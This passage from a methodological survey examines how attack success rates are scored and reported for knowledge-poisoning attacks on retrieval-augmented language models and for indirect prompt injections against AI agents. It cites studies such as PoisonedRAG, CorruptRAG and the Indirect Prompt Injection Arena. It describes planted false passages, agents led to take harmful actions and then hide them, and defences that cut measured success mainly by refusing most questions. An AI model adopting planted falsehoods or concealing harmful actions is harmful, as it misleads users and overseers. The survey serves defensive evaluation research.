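Korn counted the attack as a success when the debate system listed both Wipro's real chief executive and the attacker's choice, but other researchers would have called it a failure. Papers often describe their scoring rule in a sentence or two, even though two common rules applied to the same 100 saved answers can give success rates of 60% and 11%.

### Four scoring rules

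Suppose a user asks an assistant to find out who runs OpenAI and send that person an invitation, and an attacker has planted a passage naming Tim Cook. The table shows how four rules would score invented outcomes.

| Reply and action | Reply contains "Tim Cook" | Judge says the reply endorses Cook | Reply contains "Tim Cook" but not "Sam Altman" | Program finds an invitation to Cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
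| "Tim Cook is the CEO, so I've invited him." Invites Cook. | Success | Success | Success | Success |
| "One source names Tim Cook, but I couldn't confirm it." Invites nobody. | Success | Failure | Success | Failure |
| "Sam Altman is the CEO, though one source names Tim Cook." Invites Altman. | Success | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| "Done. I've invited the CEO." Invites Cook. | Failure | Failure | Failure | Success |

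Zou and colleagues used the first rule, string matching, for PoisonedRAG. They rejected exact matching because it would treat "Sam Altman" and "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" as different answers. They checked string matching against human evaluation on five models. The two methods' success rates differed by at most five percentage points for the black-box attack and eight for the white-box attack, where Vicuna-7B had the largest gap, with 96% by string matching and 88% by hand.

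String matching was a reasonable choice for that experiment because nearly all the retrieved passages came from the attacker, so the models had little reason to discuss two answers. String matching works less well when a system compares conflicting sources and explains its choice. For example, Qian's fluent passages succeeded 68.9% of the time by string matching but 57.5% of the time according to a GPT-4 judge.

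Two answers from Korn's experiment show how checking for names can misjudge an attack. Asked who has won the most Gold Gloves at shortstop, the plain pipeline answered Omar Vizquel, adding that many sources listed Ozzie Smith but the latest data confirmed Vizquel. The agent answered Ozzie Smith and noted that one document incorrectly put Vizquel ahead. Both answers contain both names, but only the plain pipeline gave the wrong one as its answer. Searching for the attacker's answer would count both as successful attacks, and also requiring the correct name to be absent would count both as failed attacks.

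Korn avoided both errors by having a language model judge which answer each response gave. Under the CorruptRAG-AK attack, about 92% of the plain pipeline's responses contained the target answer, but the ASR based on the model's judgments was 83.0%. This stricter rule explains most of the difference between 83.0% and the 95% that Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported for the same attack.

Requiring the correct answer to be absent can also exclude real successes. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) attacked a LightRAG system that answers questions about UK building rules. LightRAG retrieves text passages along with a graph of facts extracted from them. In one test, He planted fake notices that a 2026 amendment had changed a measurement, such as the width of an escape stair from 800 mm to 900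 mm.

All 18 answers in this test gave the false measurement as the current one. None counted as a successful attack, because each also gave the true value as the older requirement. The scoring rules marked many of these answers correct, although anyone who followed the answers would use the wrong measurement. The same problem could lead researchers to underestimate CorruptRAG, which also works by calling the correct answer outdated.

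Some researchers report hedged answers separately. In *PURPOSE*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single document describing a false recent event, then had a judge decide whether each answer supported the correct answer, the target, both or neither. Their strict ASR counts answers that support only the target, and their broader ASR also includes those that treat both as plausible.

With DeepSeek-V3.2 on HotpotQA, the narrower and broader attack success rates (ASRs) were 97% and 98% for plain RAG, but 46% and 78% for MADAM-RAG, the debate design that Korn reimplemented. The broader rate for MADAM-RAG includes the 32% of answers that supported both the correct answer and the attacker's. Those answers also count towards its accuracy of 51%, so its accuracy and broader ASR add up to 129%.

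A paper that uses a language-model judge may still count an attack as successful when the response merely mentions the attacker's answer. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) does this, although its judge can detect paraphrases that string matching would miss. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) instead uses its judge to check whether the response adopts the attacker's answer.

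When the target is an agent, a program can often check whether the attack caused a particular action, such as a click or a payment. This avoids having to interpret the reply, but it misses harm done through words alone, such as bad advice that the user follows. Some benchmarks also check the reply, as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena did in most of its scenarios.

### Scoring a defence on matched answers

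The choice of rule matters even more when researchers test a defence, because a defence can change how a response mentions a false answer as well as whether it presents that answer as true. *Prevented is Not Protected*, by Dahal and Xiong, proposes Aligned RAG Evaluation to separate these effects. For each question, they save four answers, one for each combination of clean or poisoned retrieval and defence off or on.

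Let T be 1 if an answer counts as a success for the attacker under the chosen rule and 0 otherwise. The subscripts c and p mean clean and poisoned retrieval, and 0 and 1 mean that the defence is off or on. Let r be the average of T over all questions. Then

prevention P = share of questions with T_p0 = 1 and T_p1 = 0,

introduction J = share of questions with T_p0 = 0 and T_p1 = 1,

net reduction N = P − J = r_p0 − r_p1.

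A paper that reports only P / r_p0, the share of successful attacks that a defence stopped, leaves out the new failures in J. Comparing the ASR with and without the defence gives N, which includes those failures but doesn't show how many individual answers got worse.

Dahal and Xiong ran PoisonedRAG on 100 questions from each of two datasets, with Llama-3-8B as the generator. They tested three defences. KeywordAgg answers from each passage separately and combines the keywords. TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages, then has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and its own knowledge. The third is a prompt telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. Dahal and Xiong adapted KeywordAgg and TrustRAG from published systems, so their results may not match those of the original versions.

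With one planted passage per question, the number of successes out of 100 was as follows. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, could also answer "uncertain".

| Defence | HotpotQA, string match | HotpotQA, judge (uncertain) | Natural Questions, string match | Natural Questions, judge (uncertain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 (9) | 64 | 42 (11) |
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 (13) | 42 | 20 (13) |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 (10) | 46 | 7 (11) |
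| Cautious prompt | 72 | 61 (10) | 70 | 55 (13) |

Measured by string matching, TrustRAG did not change the number of successful attacks on HotpotQA. It prevented 20 successes and introduced 20 others, so P and J were both 20% and N was zero. But by the judge's scoring, it removed more than two thirds of the successes.

Dahal and Xiong reviewed all 40 changed cases by hand and confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only six of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 supposed introductions, the defended system had mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it. The defence therefore had a net gain of ten questions across these cases, which string matching missed.

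The judge's verdicts show a larger gain of 24. If they matched the human reviewers' verdicts on those 40 cases, most of the remaining 14 must come from questions where the attacker's answer appeared in both systems' responses but only the undefended system endorsed it. TrustRAG often gives long explanations, with a median of about 170 words on a separate set of clean questions, which makes it more likely to mention an answer without endorsing it.

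Long explanations may also be why the defence seemed to do harm when there was no attack. With clean retrieval, the attacker's answer appeared in 17 of the undefended system's 100 answers to the HotpotQA questions and in 29 of TrustRAG's. Dahal and Xiong measure this change as H = r_c1 − r_c0. They also calculate N + H, the amount by which a defence narrows the gap between poisoned and clean results. For TrustRAG this is 12 points, all from the higher clean rate. They report N, H and N + H together because a defence can improve N + H by making clean answers worse.

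On Natural Questions, which of two defences looks better depends on the scoring rule. String matching counts 42 successful attacks against KeywordAgg and 46 against TrustRAG, while the judge counts 20 against KeywordAgg and seven against TrustRAG. TrustRAG would still do better under the judge if all 11 of its uncertain answers were successful attacks and none of KeywordAgg's were, because its total would be 18. Under both rules, the cautious prompt made the system more vulnerable.

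A rule can also give the wrong result when the experiment saves only part of each answer. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's code saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final responses. Recovering the full text raised KeywordAgg's string-match count on HotpotQA from 23 to 60 with one planted passage, and from 26 to 91 with five.

### How accurate are the judges?

Language-model judges usually agree with people in tests on poisoned RAG answers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that their judge and a person chose the same label, out of four, for 293 of 300 answers. In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), the judge matched the majority of three annotators on 98 of 100. But agreement on a sample doesn't guarantee an accurate ASR, because the effect of a judge's errors depends on how often attacks succeed.

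Lu and colleagues report enough detail to calculate this. Three researchers labelled 300 answers and took a majority vote. The judge recognised 195 of the 202 real successes and wrongly counted eight of the 98 failures as successes. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the judge's ASR was 67.7% and the humans' was 67.3%. In general,

measured ASR = a × s + (1 − a) × f,

where a is the true ASR, s is the share of real successes the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Here s is about 97% and f is about 8%. If a defence cut the true ASR to 5% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the measured ASR would be about 13%. A judge that works well on undefended systems can therefore greatly overstate the attacks that get past a strong defence.

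Judges in other studies also overcounted successes. In *Cordon-MAS*, the judge disagreed with the annotators twice, both times because it counted a hedged mention as an endorsement, so the paper treats its ASR as an upper bound. In *SynChain* (2026), the judge used execution logs to decide whether an attack on a computer-using agent had worked. It agreed with people on 96 of 100 runs, and in the other four it counted a failed attack as a success.

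A judge's apparent accuracy can depend heavily on how uncertain labels are counted. *Prevented is Not Protected* reports a blinded check of 100 outputs, 95 of which had a target answer to judge. The judge gave a definite label for whether the output endorsed that answer in 69 of these cases, and agreed with the human in 64 of the 69, or 93%. Counting the 26 uncertain labels as disagreements lowers the agreement rate to 67%. Dahal and Xiong deliberately included many disputed cases, so agreement on ordinary outputs is probably higher.

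A judge can also agree with human labels on most responses but be unreliable for one category. Korn's judge sorted responses into seven categories and matched the human labels on 86.5% of 384 responses. One category was for correct answers that also pointed out a problem with the evidence. The judge found all 16 real examples but put about 17 other responses in this category, so its precision there was only 48.5%. Based on the judge's labels, the agent detected the contradiction in 14.9% of responses under CorruptRAG-AK, but Korn's corrected estimate is 7–8%.

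This error has little effect on the ASR, because most of the mislabelled responses were still correct. Errors in labelling hedges matter more, since hedges can count as successful attacks. About a quarter of the responses that the judge labelled as hedging belonged in another category. The debate system may be especially affected, because nearly all the successful attacks on it were hedges and it listed its answers in an unusual format. Korn's validation sample was too small to check the judge's accuracy on each design separately.

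Research on jailbreaks gives stronger reason to doubt judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges of harmful text with 6,642 human labels and found that they did only slightly better than chance on average. The test was harder than usual because people labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful. Deciding whether an answer endorses Tim Cook is probably easier than deciding whether a text is harmful, so RAG judges may do better.

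However, the paper also found that judge errors account for much of the measured success of some attacks, and the same could happen with RAG. An attacker who tries many versions and keeps one that the judge accepts will tend to select versions that the judge accepted by mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 8% of failed attempts, independently each time, it will accept at least one of ten failed attempts about 57% of the time.

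### How refusals are counted

A refusal counts as a success in a denial-of-service attack, but in a targeted attack it counts as a failure, just as a correct answer does. A defence can therefore reach a very low attack success rate (ASR) against targeted attacks by making the system refuse most questions.

Yingyan He tested defences against an attack on LightRAG that planted false relationships between facts. One defence excluded passages from documents that weren't on an approved list. Another checked each sentence of the answer against its cited evidence and withheld the answer if any sentence lacked support. The results come from 72 poisoned questions, each asked three times, and 78 clean ones. Refusals count as wrong in both accuracy columns.

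| Defence | ASR | Refused, poisoned questions | Correct, poisoned questions | Correct, clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Approved documents only | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Sentence check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The sentence check reduced the ASR by about as much as refusing questions at random would have. With the check in place, the system refused 72.2% of questions. Refusing that share at random would have reduced the ASR from 15.7% to 4.4%, and the measured figure was 4.6%. Ten of the 60 answers the system did give (16.7%) were successful attacks, slightly above the rate with no defence. Judged by ASR alone, however, the sentence check looks almost as good as the document filter, and combining them looks perfect.

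The sentence check never found that the evidence contradicted an answer. It withheld answers only because it couldn't confirm them. The document filter didn't recognise false claims either, but it removed the planted passages and still let the system answer.

Measuring accuracy only on the answers given can also be misleading. With both defences on, the system answered only 23% of the poisoned questions, and 84% of those answers were correct. It therefore answered 19.4% of all poisoned questions correctly, which is the figure in the table.

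The same behaviour would count as a successful attack if the attacker wanted the system to refuse. With a third defence added, which checked the graph for false values, the system refused about 80% of poisoned questions. In a denial-of-service test, that would be an ASR of about 80%. But the sentence check also withheld 73% of answers to clean questions, so the defence caused most of the refusals on poisoned questions.

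He also measured disruption, the share of answers missing the correct value for any reason, including refusal. In a repeat of the same attack, turning on all three defences reduced the ASR from 15.7% to zero but raised disruption from 52.8% to 88.4%. An operator who saw only the ASR would think the defences had solved the problem.

In the thesis's literature review, he found no defence paper that reported the share of refusals alongside the ASR, although some gave accuracy figures from which readers could partly infer it. A defence can also lose useful answers without refusing. Dahal and Xiong couldn't establish whether TrustRAG stayed useful on clean questions, because their judge was uncertain whether 147 of its 200 HotpotQA answers were correct.

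### How much harm a success does

An attack success rate gives every success the same weight. An attack that makes an agent overpay a bill by $10 half the time costs $5 per attempt on average. One that works only 1% of the time but costs $10,000 when it succeeds averages $100 per attempt, 20 times as much.

*From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) measures harm directly for agents with persistent memory. The measure, called counterfactual memory regret, compares how an agent performs with altered and clean memories:

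regret = expected loss with the altered memory − expected loss with the clean memory.

Using regret instead of success rate to choose which false memory to plant led to substantially larger losses (numerical penalties for bad outcomes) while keeping most of the gain in success rate. An attacker who cares about damage may therefore choose a different attack from the one with the highest success rate.

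Yingyan He tried a simpler approach, weighting each question from 1 to 3 by how much a wrong answer would affect safety. The weighted error rate is Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is question i's weight and eᵢ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. Across 97 test runs, weighting raised the error rate by an average of only half a percentage point.

This is weak evidence that severity doesn't matter. Of the 150 questions, 93 had the highest weight, so weighting couldn't change the result much. The weights were also unreliable, since a second, blind rating gave the same weight for only 91 questions.

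Attacks with the same ASR can also differ in the harm they could cause, depending on whether they loosen or tighten a requirement. Lowering the required height of a roof-edge barrier from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm could put people at risk, while widening an escape stair mostly adds cost. In paired tests on 127 questions, false values that loosened a requirement and false values that tightened it both succeeded 18.1% of the time.

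Harm also depends on whether the user has any reason to doubt the answer. In a separate test, He had the model rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. On the clean collection, 91.4% of the answers with the highest rating were correct. On the poisoned collection, the model gave three quarters of its answers the highest rating, but only 61.6% of those were correct.

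## What is the success rate a percentage of?

A scoring rule determines which answers count as successes, but a percentage also needs a denominator, and papers use very different ones. Korn reports success rates of 31%, 33%, 49% and 52% for the same attack, all calculated from a single set of answers by the plain pipeline. The choice of denominator matters even more for agents. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants succeeded at least once in 35.1% of the scenarios.

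### Four rates from one experiment

Korn's attack planted one plainly written false passage per question. The table gives its success rate on the plain pipeline for four sets of questions, with 95% intervals. The question counts are derived from his percentages, and the last is an estimate.

| Questions counted | Number | ASR | What the rate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 921 | 32.8% (29.8–35.8%) | How often the attack works on the whole system |
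| Retriever returned the false passage | 566 | 52.1% (48.1–56.2%) | How often it works once the model has the passage |
| System was right without an attack | 847 | 30.7% (27.6–33.8%) | How many correct answers the attack replaces |
| Both | about 520 | 49.3% (44.9–53.7%) | How many correct answers it replaces once the model has the passage |

The first two rows differ because the retriever missed the false passage on 38.5% of questions, and the attack succeeded only about seven times on those questions. Korn's runs on clean documents can't show how often the system gives the target answer by coincidence, because the judge had no target answer to check for in those runs.

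The 52.1% is a conditional ASR, so it would be a poor guide to other questions if the retriever had returned the plain passage mainly for easy targets. Korn's other attack, CorruptRAG-AK, provides a check because the retriever returned its passages almost every time. It succeeded on about 84% of the questions where the retriever also returned the plain passage, and on about 81% of the rest. The two groups of questions therefore seem about equally vulnerable, although the plain passages that the retriever missed might have been less convincing than those it returned.

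The third row leaves out 74 questions that the pipeline got wrong without an attack. The false passage succeeded on about 42 of them (57%), nearly twice its rate on the others. An operator may not care much about these questions, since users were already getting wrong answers, but an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer would count them.

This condition also gives each design its own set of questions. Korn's debate system answered only about 521 questions correctly without an attack, compared with 847 for the plain pipeline, so their attack success rates are percentages of different sets of questions. Korn also ran each experimental condition only once, at a setting where the model's answers vary between runs, so some questions are included or excluded by chance.

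### Which questions stay in the test

Researchers often filter the questions before calculating a success rate. Korn began with 3,452 questions from Natural Questions and kept about a third, those for which the retriever found a correct passage in its top ten. He then dropped 229 for which a language model judged the attacker's supposedly wrong answer to be valid, because on those questions he could not have told a fooled system from a correct one.

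The first filter could push the success rate either way. It guarantees that the model has some correct evidence, which should help it resist the attack. But if a question's correct passage is easy to find, its false passage probably is too. If the attack worked on 60% of the roughly 2,300 questions that this filter removed, including them would raise the overall rate from 33% to about 52%. If it worked on 10% of them, the rate would fall to about 17%. The filter suits Korn's aim of studying conflicting evidence, but his 32.8% isn't an estimate for all of Natural Questions.

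For RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues instead dropped questions on which the system already gave the attacker's answer. The effect is easiest to see with a refusal attack. Suppose a system refuses 10 of 100 questions normally, and an attack makes it refuse 50 of the other 90. Counting every question, the ASR is 60%. Dropping the ten that it already refused gives 50/90, or 56%. Subtracting the normal refusal rate gives a rise of 50 percentage points. A paper could reasonably report any of these, and a reader who doesn't know which one it chose could mistake the differences between them for differences between attacks. (The upgrade rate for routers works like the 56%, since it counts only queries that first went to the weak model.)

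### Attempts, scenarios and attackers

Tests with human attackers add another choice, because each person can try many times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* gives three rates for each model in the Arena:

| What the percentage counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% of 12,000 | 8.5% of 19,600 |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 35.1% of 37 | 100% of 37 |
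| Known successful attacks that worked when rerun | 2.5% of 2,679 | 45% of 2,679 |

Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus in the first row and about three times as vulnerable in the second. The first row is closest to the share of hostile emails that would get through if real attackers wrote emails like the participants'. The second shows whether anyone in a large group eventually succeeded.

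The scenario rate depends heavily on the number of attempts, because further attempts can only add to the number of broken scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so a competition twice as long would probably have left the per-attempt rate at about 0.5%. The scenario rate of 35.1% could only have stayed the same or risen.

The rates in the third row depend on which models the attacks came from. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 had succeeded against Gemini and only 44 against Opus. A collection drawn mostly from attacks on robust models would have given higher rates for both.

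The success rate also depends on whether it is a percentage of all attempts or only of those submitted for judging. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it. Across all models, the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The 3.2% rate counts an attempt that worked as a failure if the participant didn't submit it.

Most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent also hid what it had done. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on its reply, which gives the 8.5% success rate. For Opus, only about 24% of the attempts with a harmful action passed the check, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of all attempts, four times its reported success rate. The 2% is the relevant rate for an operator worried about stolen files.

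A rate per attacker would be the share of participants who succeeded at least once. Participants averaged about 19 successes each, but this average is a poor guide to a typical participant, because the 50 most active people accounted for around 88% of the successes. Those 50 averaged about 150 each, and the other 414 averaged two or three.

### What happens after many tries

A success rate of 0.5% sounds safe until someone tries 100 times. If every attempt has the same chance and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

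1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

The Arena's results show how far off this calculation can be. Opus faced about 324 attempts per scenario on average. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, a scenario with that many attempts would have an 80% chance of being broken. Participants should therefore have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13.

Part of the gap may come from participants spreading their attempts unevenly. But the attempts also weren't independent, and they didn't all have the same chance of success. Some scenarios were much harder than others, and people reused attacks, so a hundred attempts might contain only a few different ideas. The attacks also varied widely in how often they worked, and at least half of those that had succeeded against Opus worked again on a rerun. The 0.5% is an average over a few attacks that often work and many that almost never do. A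 bad attack may fail 100 times in a row, while one that works half the time has an 88% chance of succeeding within three tries.

Some researchers report ASR@k, the share of targets on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. ASR@1 allows one attempt per target and ASR@10 allows ten. If target i has a chance pᵢ on each attempt, and attempts on the same target are independent, then

ASR@k = (1/M) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ],

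where M is the number of targets. Two systems with the same ASR@1 can have very different values of ASR@10. Imagine one system where each of ten questions has a 5% chance of falling, and another where one question has a 50% chance and the other nine have none. Both have an ASR@1 of 5%. After ten attempts per question, the first reaches 40% and the second only 10%. ASR@10 therefore has to come from real repeated attempts, since the average alone can't predict it.

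The attack in *InceptionRAG* gets much of its success from extra tries. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 25 queries per target, changing the planted text after each failure and stopping at the first success. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate with a single fixed version was 50.0% on Natural Questions and 22.0% on MS MARCO. With the full allowance, it was 88.0% and 83.3%. Comparing the 83.3% with another attack's single-try rate would be unfair to the other attack. (The paper's single-try figure for MS MARCO is itself uncertain. It also attributes 51.9% of the successes there to the first query, which would make the rate about 43%.)

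The paper reports that successful attacks took an average of 2.0 queries on Natural Questions and 4.1 on MS MARCO. These averages leave out the targets where the attack failed. If each failure used all 25 queries, the averages across all targets would be about 4.8 and 7.6.

### The bypass rate

When researchers test a defence, they sometimes count only the attacks that had worked without it. *InceptionRAG* calls the result the bypass rate:

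bypass rate = attacks that succeed both without and with the defence / attacks that succeed without it.

The bypass rate measures how well a defence stops attacks that work without it, but a weak attack can still have a high bypass rate. One of the paper's defences discards passages that contradict the rest. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG and InceptionRAG bypassed it at similar rates, 68.6% and 71.5%. Without the defence, however, PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 32.3% of questions, compared with 88.0% for InceptionRAG. With the defence on, their success rates were 20.1% and 56.5%.

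The bypass rate also leaves out attacks that succeed only when the defence is on, which Dahal and Xiong found can be common. On the same questions and answers, the defended ASR equals the undefended ASR times the bypass rate, plus the share of attacks that newly succeed, so it can't be lower than the product.

In *InceptionRAG*, the product of the two rates matches the reported ASR for a defence that uses a language model to inspect each passage (88.0% × 54.5% = 48.0%). For a defence based on the model's attention, the product is 79.6% (88.0% × 90.4%), but the reported ASR is 72.3%. The two figures presumably come from different runs or different sets of questions. The 72.3% is safer to quote because it describes the whole attack against a defended system.

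### How precise is 97 out of 100?

PoisonedRAG's 97% comes from 100 questions, and another 100 of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a measured rate p from n independent trials, its ends are

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 97 successes in 100, it runs from about 91.5% to 99.0%. The simpler textbook formula gives 93.7% to 100.3%, and a success rate can't exceed 100%.

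Rates near 50% are less certain. Black-box PoisonedRAG's 62% in RAG Security Bench, also from 100 questions, has an interval of about 52% to 71%, so the white-box version's 64% is no evidence that access to the retriever helped. A defence that lets through none of 100 attacks could still have a true failure rate of 3.7%. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

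These intervals account only for chance in which questions the researchers sampled, not for a biased judge or a filter that removed two thirds of the dataset.

### Runs, pairs and clusters

Running the same questions again helps less than it might seem. Zhang and colleagues ran each test in RAG Security Bench five times and left out the variance because it was small. That tells readers the results are repeatable on those 100 questions. It doesn't turn them into 500. If question i succeeds with probability pᵢ, and researchers run M randomly chosen questions R times each, the variance of the average is

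Var(pᵢ)/M + mean[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(M × R).

More runs shrink only the second term. If every question either always fails or always succeeds, that term is zero and extra runs add no precision. Treating the five runs as 500 separate questions would give an interval of about 58–66% for the 62%, which is far too narrow.

Repeated runs are still useful for finding out which questions are reliably vulnerable, and for measuring ASR@k.

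When two attacks are tested on the same questions, comparing their results question by question can give a clearer answer than comparing their separate intervals. Suppose one attack succeeds on 62 of 100 questions and another on 70. If the second succeeds everywhere the first does and on eight more questions, chance is an unlikely explanation, because eight coin flips all land the same way less than 1% of the time. If instead the second succeeds on 24 questions where the first fails, and fails on 16 where the first succeeds, the gap is still eight points, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 27% of the time.

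Korn reports that on the plain pipeline, CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 472 questions where the plain false passage failed, and failed on only ten where the plain false passage succeeded. On the debate system, the counts were 288 and 125, so the outcome changed on 413 questions for a net gain of 163. Each attack was run only once, so some of those changes are probably just the model's answers varying between runs.

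Trials that share a question, a planted text or an attacker tend to succeed or fail together, which makes ordinary intervals too narrow. For groups of equal size m, the number of trials is effectively divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. Shi and colleagues' 700 trials, 100 for each malicious tool description, would be worth about 64 independent ones if ρ were 0.1. If each description either always worked or never did, they would be worth seven.

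The Arena has the same problem on a larger scale. Its success rate for agents that use tools is 4.82%, with a 95% interval of 4.68–4.96%. An interval that narrow requires about 90,000 independent attempts, but the attempts came from no more than 18 scenarios, and a few dozen people made most of them. A correlation of just 0.01 within scenarios would make the interval about seven times as wide, roughly 3.8–5.8%, before accounting for correlation between attempts by the same person. Researchers can avoid guessing the correlation by resampling whole scenarios or whole participants when they calculate the interval, though with so few scenarios the result would still be approximate.

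## Why do papers report different rates for the same attack?

Zou and colleagues reported that black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 97 of 100 questions from Natural Questions. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same code for RAG Security Bench, it succeeded on 62. In the benchmark, BadRAG succeeded 35% of the time and Phantom 0%, both also below their original results.

Chance can't explain the gap between 97% and 62%. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large between two samples of 100 questions would occur less than once in a hundred million tries. Most possible explanations involve choices that papers mention briefly or leave out.

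### The half of PoisonedRAG that reproduced

The attacker's passages made up 96% of those retrieved in both papers, so the gap in success rates must arise later, when the generator reads them.

The two papers used different language models. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write the false statements and PaLM 2 answer the questions, while the benchmark used GPT-4o-mini for both. The benchmark couldn't repeat the original test because PaLM 2 was no longer available, so it reran the attack with other models. The table compares the reruns on Natural Questions with the original results for GPT-4.

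| Set-up | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: GPT-4o-mini writes and answers | 62% | 64% |
| Benchmark: GPT-4 writes, GPT-4o-mini answers | 79% | 78% |
| Benchmark: GPT-4 writes and answers | 80% | 63% |
| Original: GPT-4 writes and answers, string matching | 97% | 99% |
| Original: the same test, scored by hand | 92% | 93% |

For the black-box attack, using a better model to write the false statements recovered 17 points of the success rate, and changing the generator added one. PoisonedRAG tests each false statement on the model that wrote it, and requests another if the statement doesn't produce the target answer. GPT-4 needed about 1.6 tries on average in the original study, while GPT-4o-mini often ran out of tries without producing a statement that worked. Zhang and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini partly for its price, estimating that the attack on Natural Questions would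 cost about $10 with it and $390 with GPT-4.

String matching accounts for perhaps another five points, which leaves 12. With 100 questions in each test, that remainder could be from about 3 to 21 points. It might come from differences in the questions or prompts, or from a change in GPT-4. The original system answered 70% of its questions correctly without an attack, compared with 82% in the benchmark, so it may have been easier to mislead.

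The white-box attack still did poorly with matched models. Its passages succeeded 63% of the time when GPT-4 generated the answers, compared with 78–82% for the same passages on the other three generators. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the rate was lower on GPT-4.

A cleaner test would use Llama-2-7B, whose weights are public and on which Zou and colleagues reported a rate of 97%. Running their released false statements on that model, with the original questions and prompt, would remove most of these differences. The benchmark's reruns used only OpenAI models.

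### One setting and two failed attacks

Zhang and colleagues suspected that BadRAG and Phantom failed because the benchmark ranks passages by cosine similarity. Both attacks did much better on Natural Questions with the dot product, so the researchers repeated the test on two more datasets.

| Attack and similarity measure | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAG, cosine | 35% | 30% | 6% |
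| BadRAG, dot product | 81% | 77% | 72% |
| Phantom, cosine | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Phantom, dot product | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The retriever returned none of Phantom's passages under cosine similarity, but they filled nearly all the places in its results under the dot product. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the rerun changed only one setting and the effect appeared on every dataset. A reader who saw only the benchmark's main table could easily conclude that Phantom doesn't work.

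### CorruptRAG-AK in three papers

Three papers report success rates between 83% and 95% for CorruptRAG-AK, the attack that presents the correct answer as outdated. All three tests used Natural Questions and a plain RAG pipeline.

| | Zhang, Chen and colleagues (original) | Zhang and colleagues (benchmark) | Korn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 95% | 88% | 83.0% |
| Generator | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini |
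| Passage writer | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 |
| Retriever | Contriever, dot product | Contriever, cosine | Contriever, dot product |
| k | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| N | 1 | 5 (inferred) | 1 |
| Questions | 100, chosen at random | 100, none answered with the target before the attack | 921, all with a correct passage in the clean top ten |
| What the judge counts | Response contains the target answer | Response matches the target answer | Response contains the target answer and isn't judged correct |

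The benchmark's N follows from its retrieval score. If j of the N planted passages are among the k retrieved, the score is

F1 = 2j / (N + k).

With k = 5, the highest possible F1 is 0.33 for one planted passage, 0.89 for four, 1 for five and 0.91 for six. CorruptRAG-AK averaged 0.95, which is possible only if five passages were planted (N = 5).

The effect of the scorer is the easiest to isolate. Korn's stricter scoring rule explains most of the gap between 83.0% and 95%, and chance could explain the rest.

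Korn describes the original scorer as string matching, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a language-model judge. They had checked both scoring methods by hand on MS MARCO and found that string matching understated PoisonedRAG's success more than CorruptRAG's. String matching put PoisonedRAG at 58% and CorruptRAG at 93%, compared with 73% and 96% by hand. Changing the scorer can therefore change the gap between two attacks, which here was 23 points by hand and 35 with string matching.

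The original paper also varied the similarity measure and k. Cosine similarity gave 97% instead of 95%, and the rate stayed similar as k rose from 5 to 30, so neither setting is a likely reason for the lower figures in the later papers.

Korn's test used a newer generator, a newer passage writer and filtered questions all at once, so their effects can't be separated. Neither paper tried both one and five planted passages on the same questions, so it is also unclear whether the extra passages mattered in the benchmark. The difference between the original rate and the benchmark's may be due to chance, since their 95% intervals overlap (about 89–98% and 80–93%).

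The three rates could also agree partly by luck, with some differences cancelling others. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested the same attack on GPT-4o and measured a rate 41 points below the original.

### How many passages the attacker gets

Comparisons between papers are most misleading when the papers give the attacker different shares of the retrieved text. The largest possible share is N/k, where N is the number of texts the attacker plants and k is the number retrieved. It was 100% in the tests by Zou and colleagues and in the benchmark, 20% in the original CorruptRAG tests, and 10% in Korn's tests.

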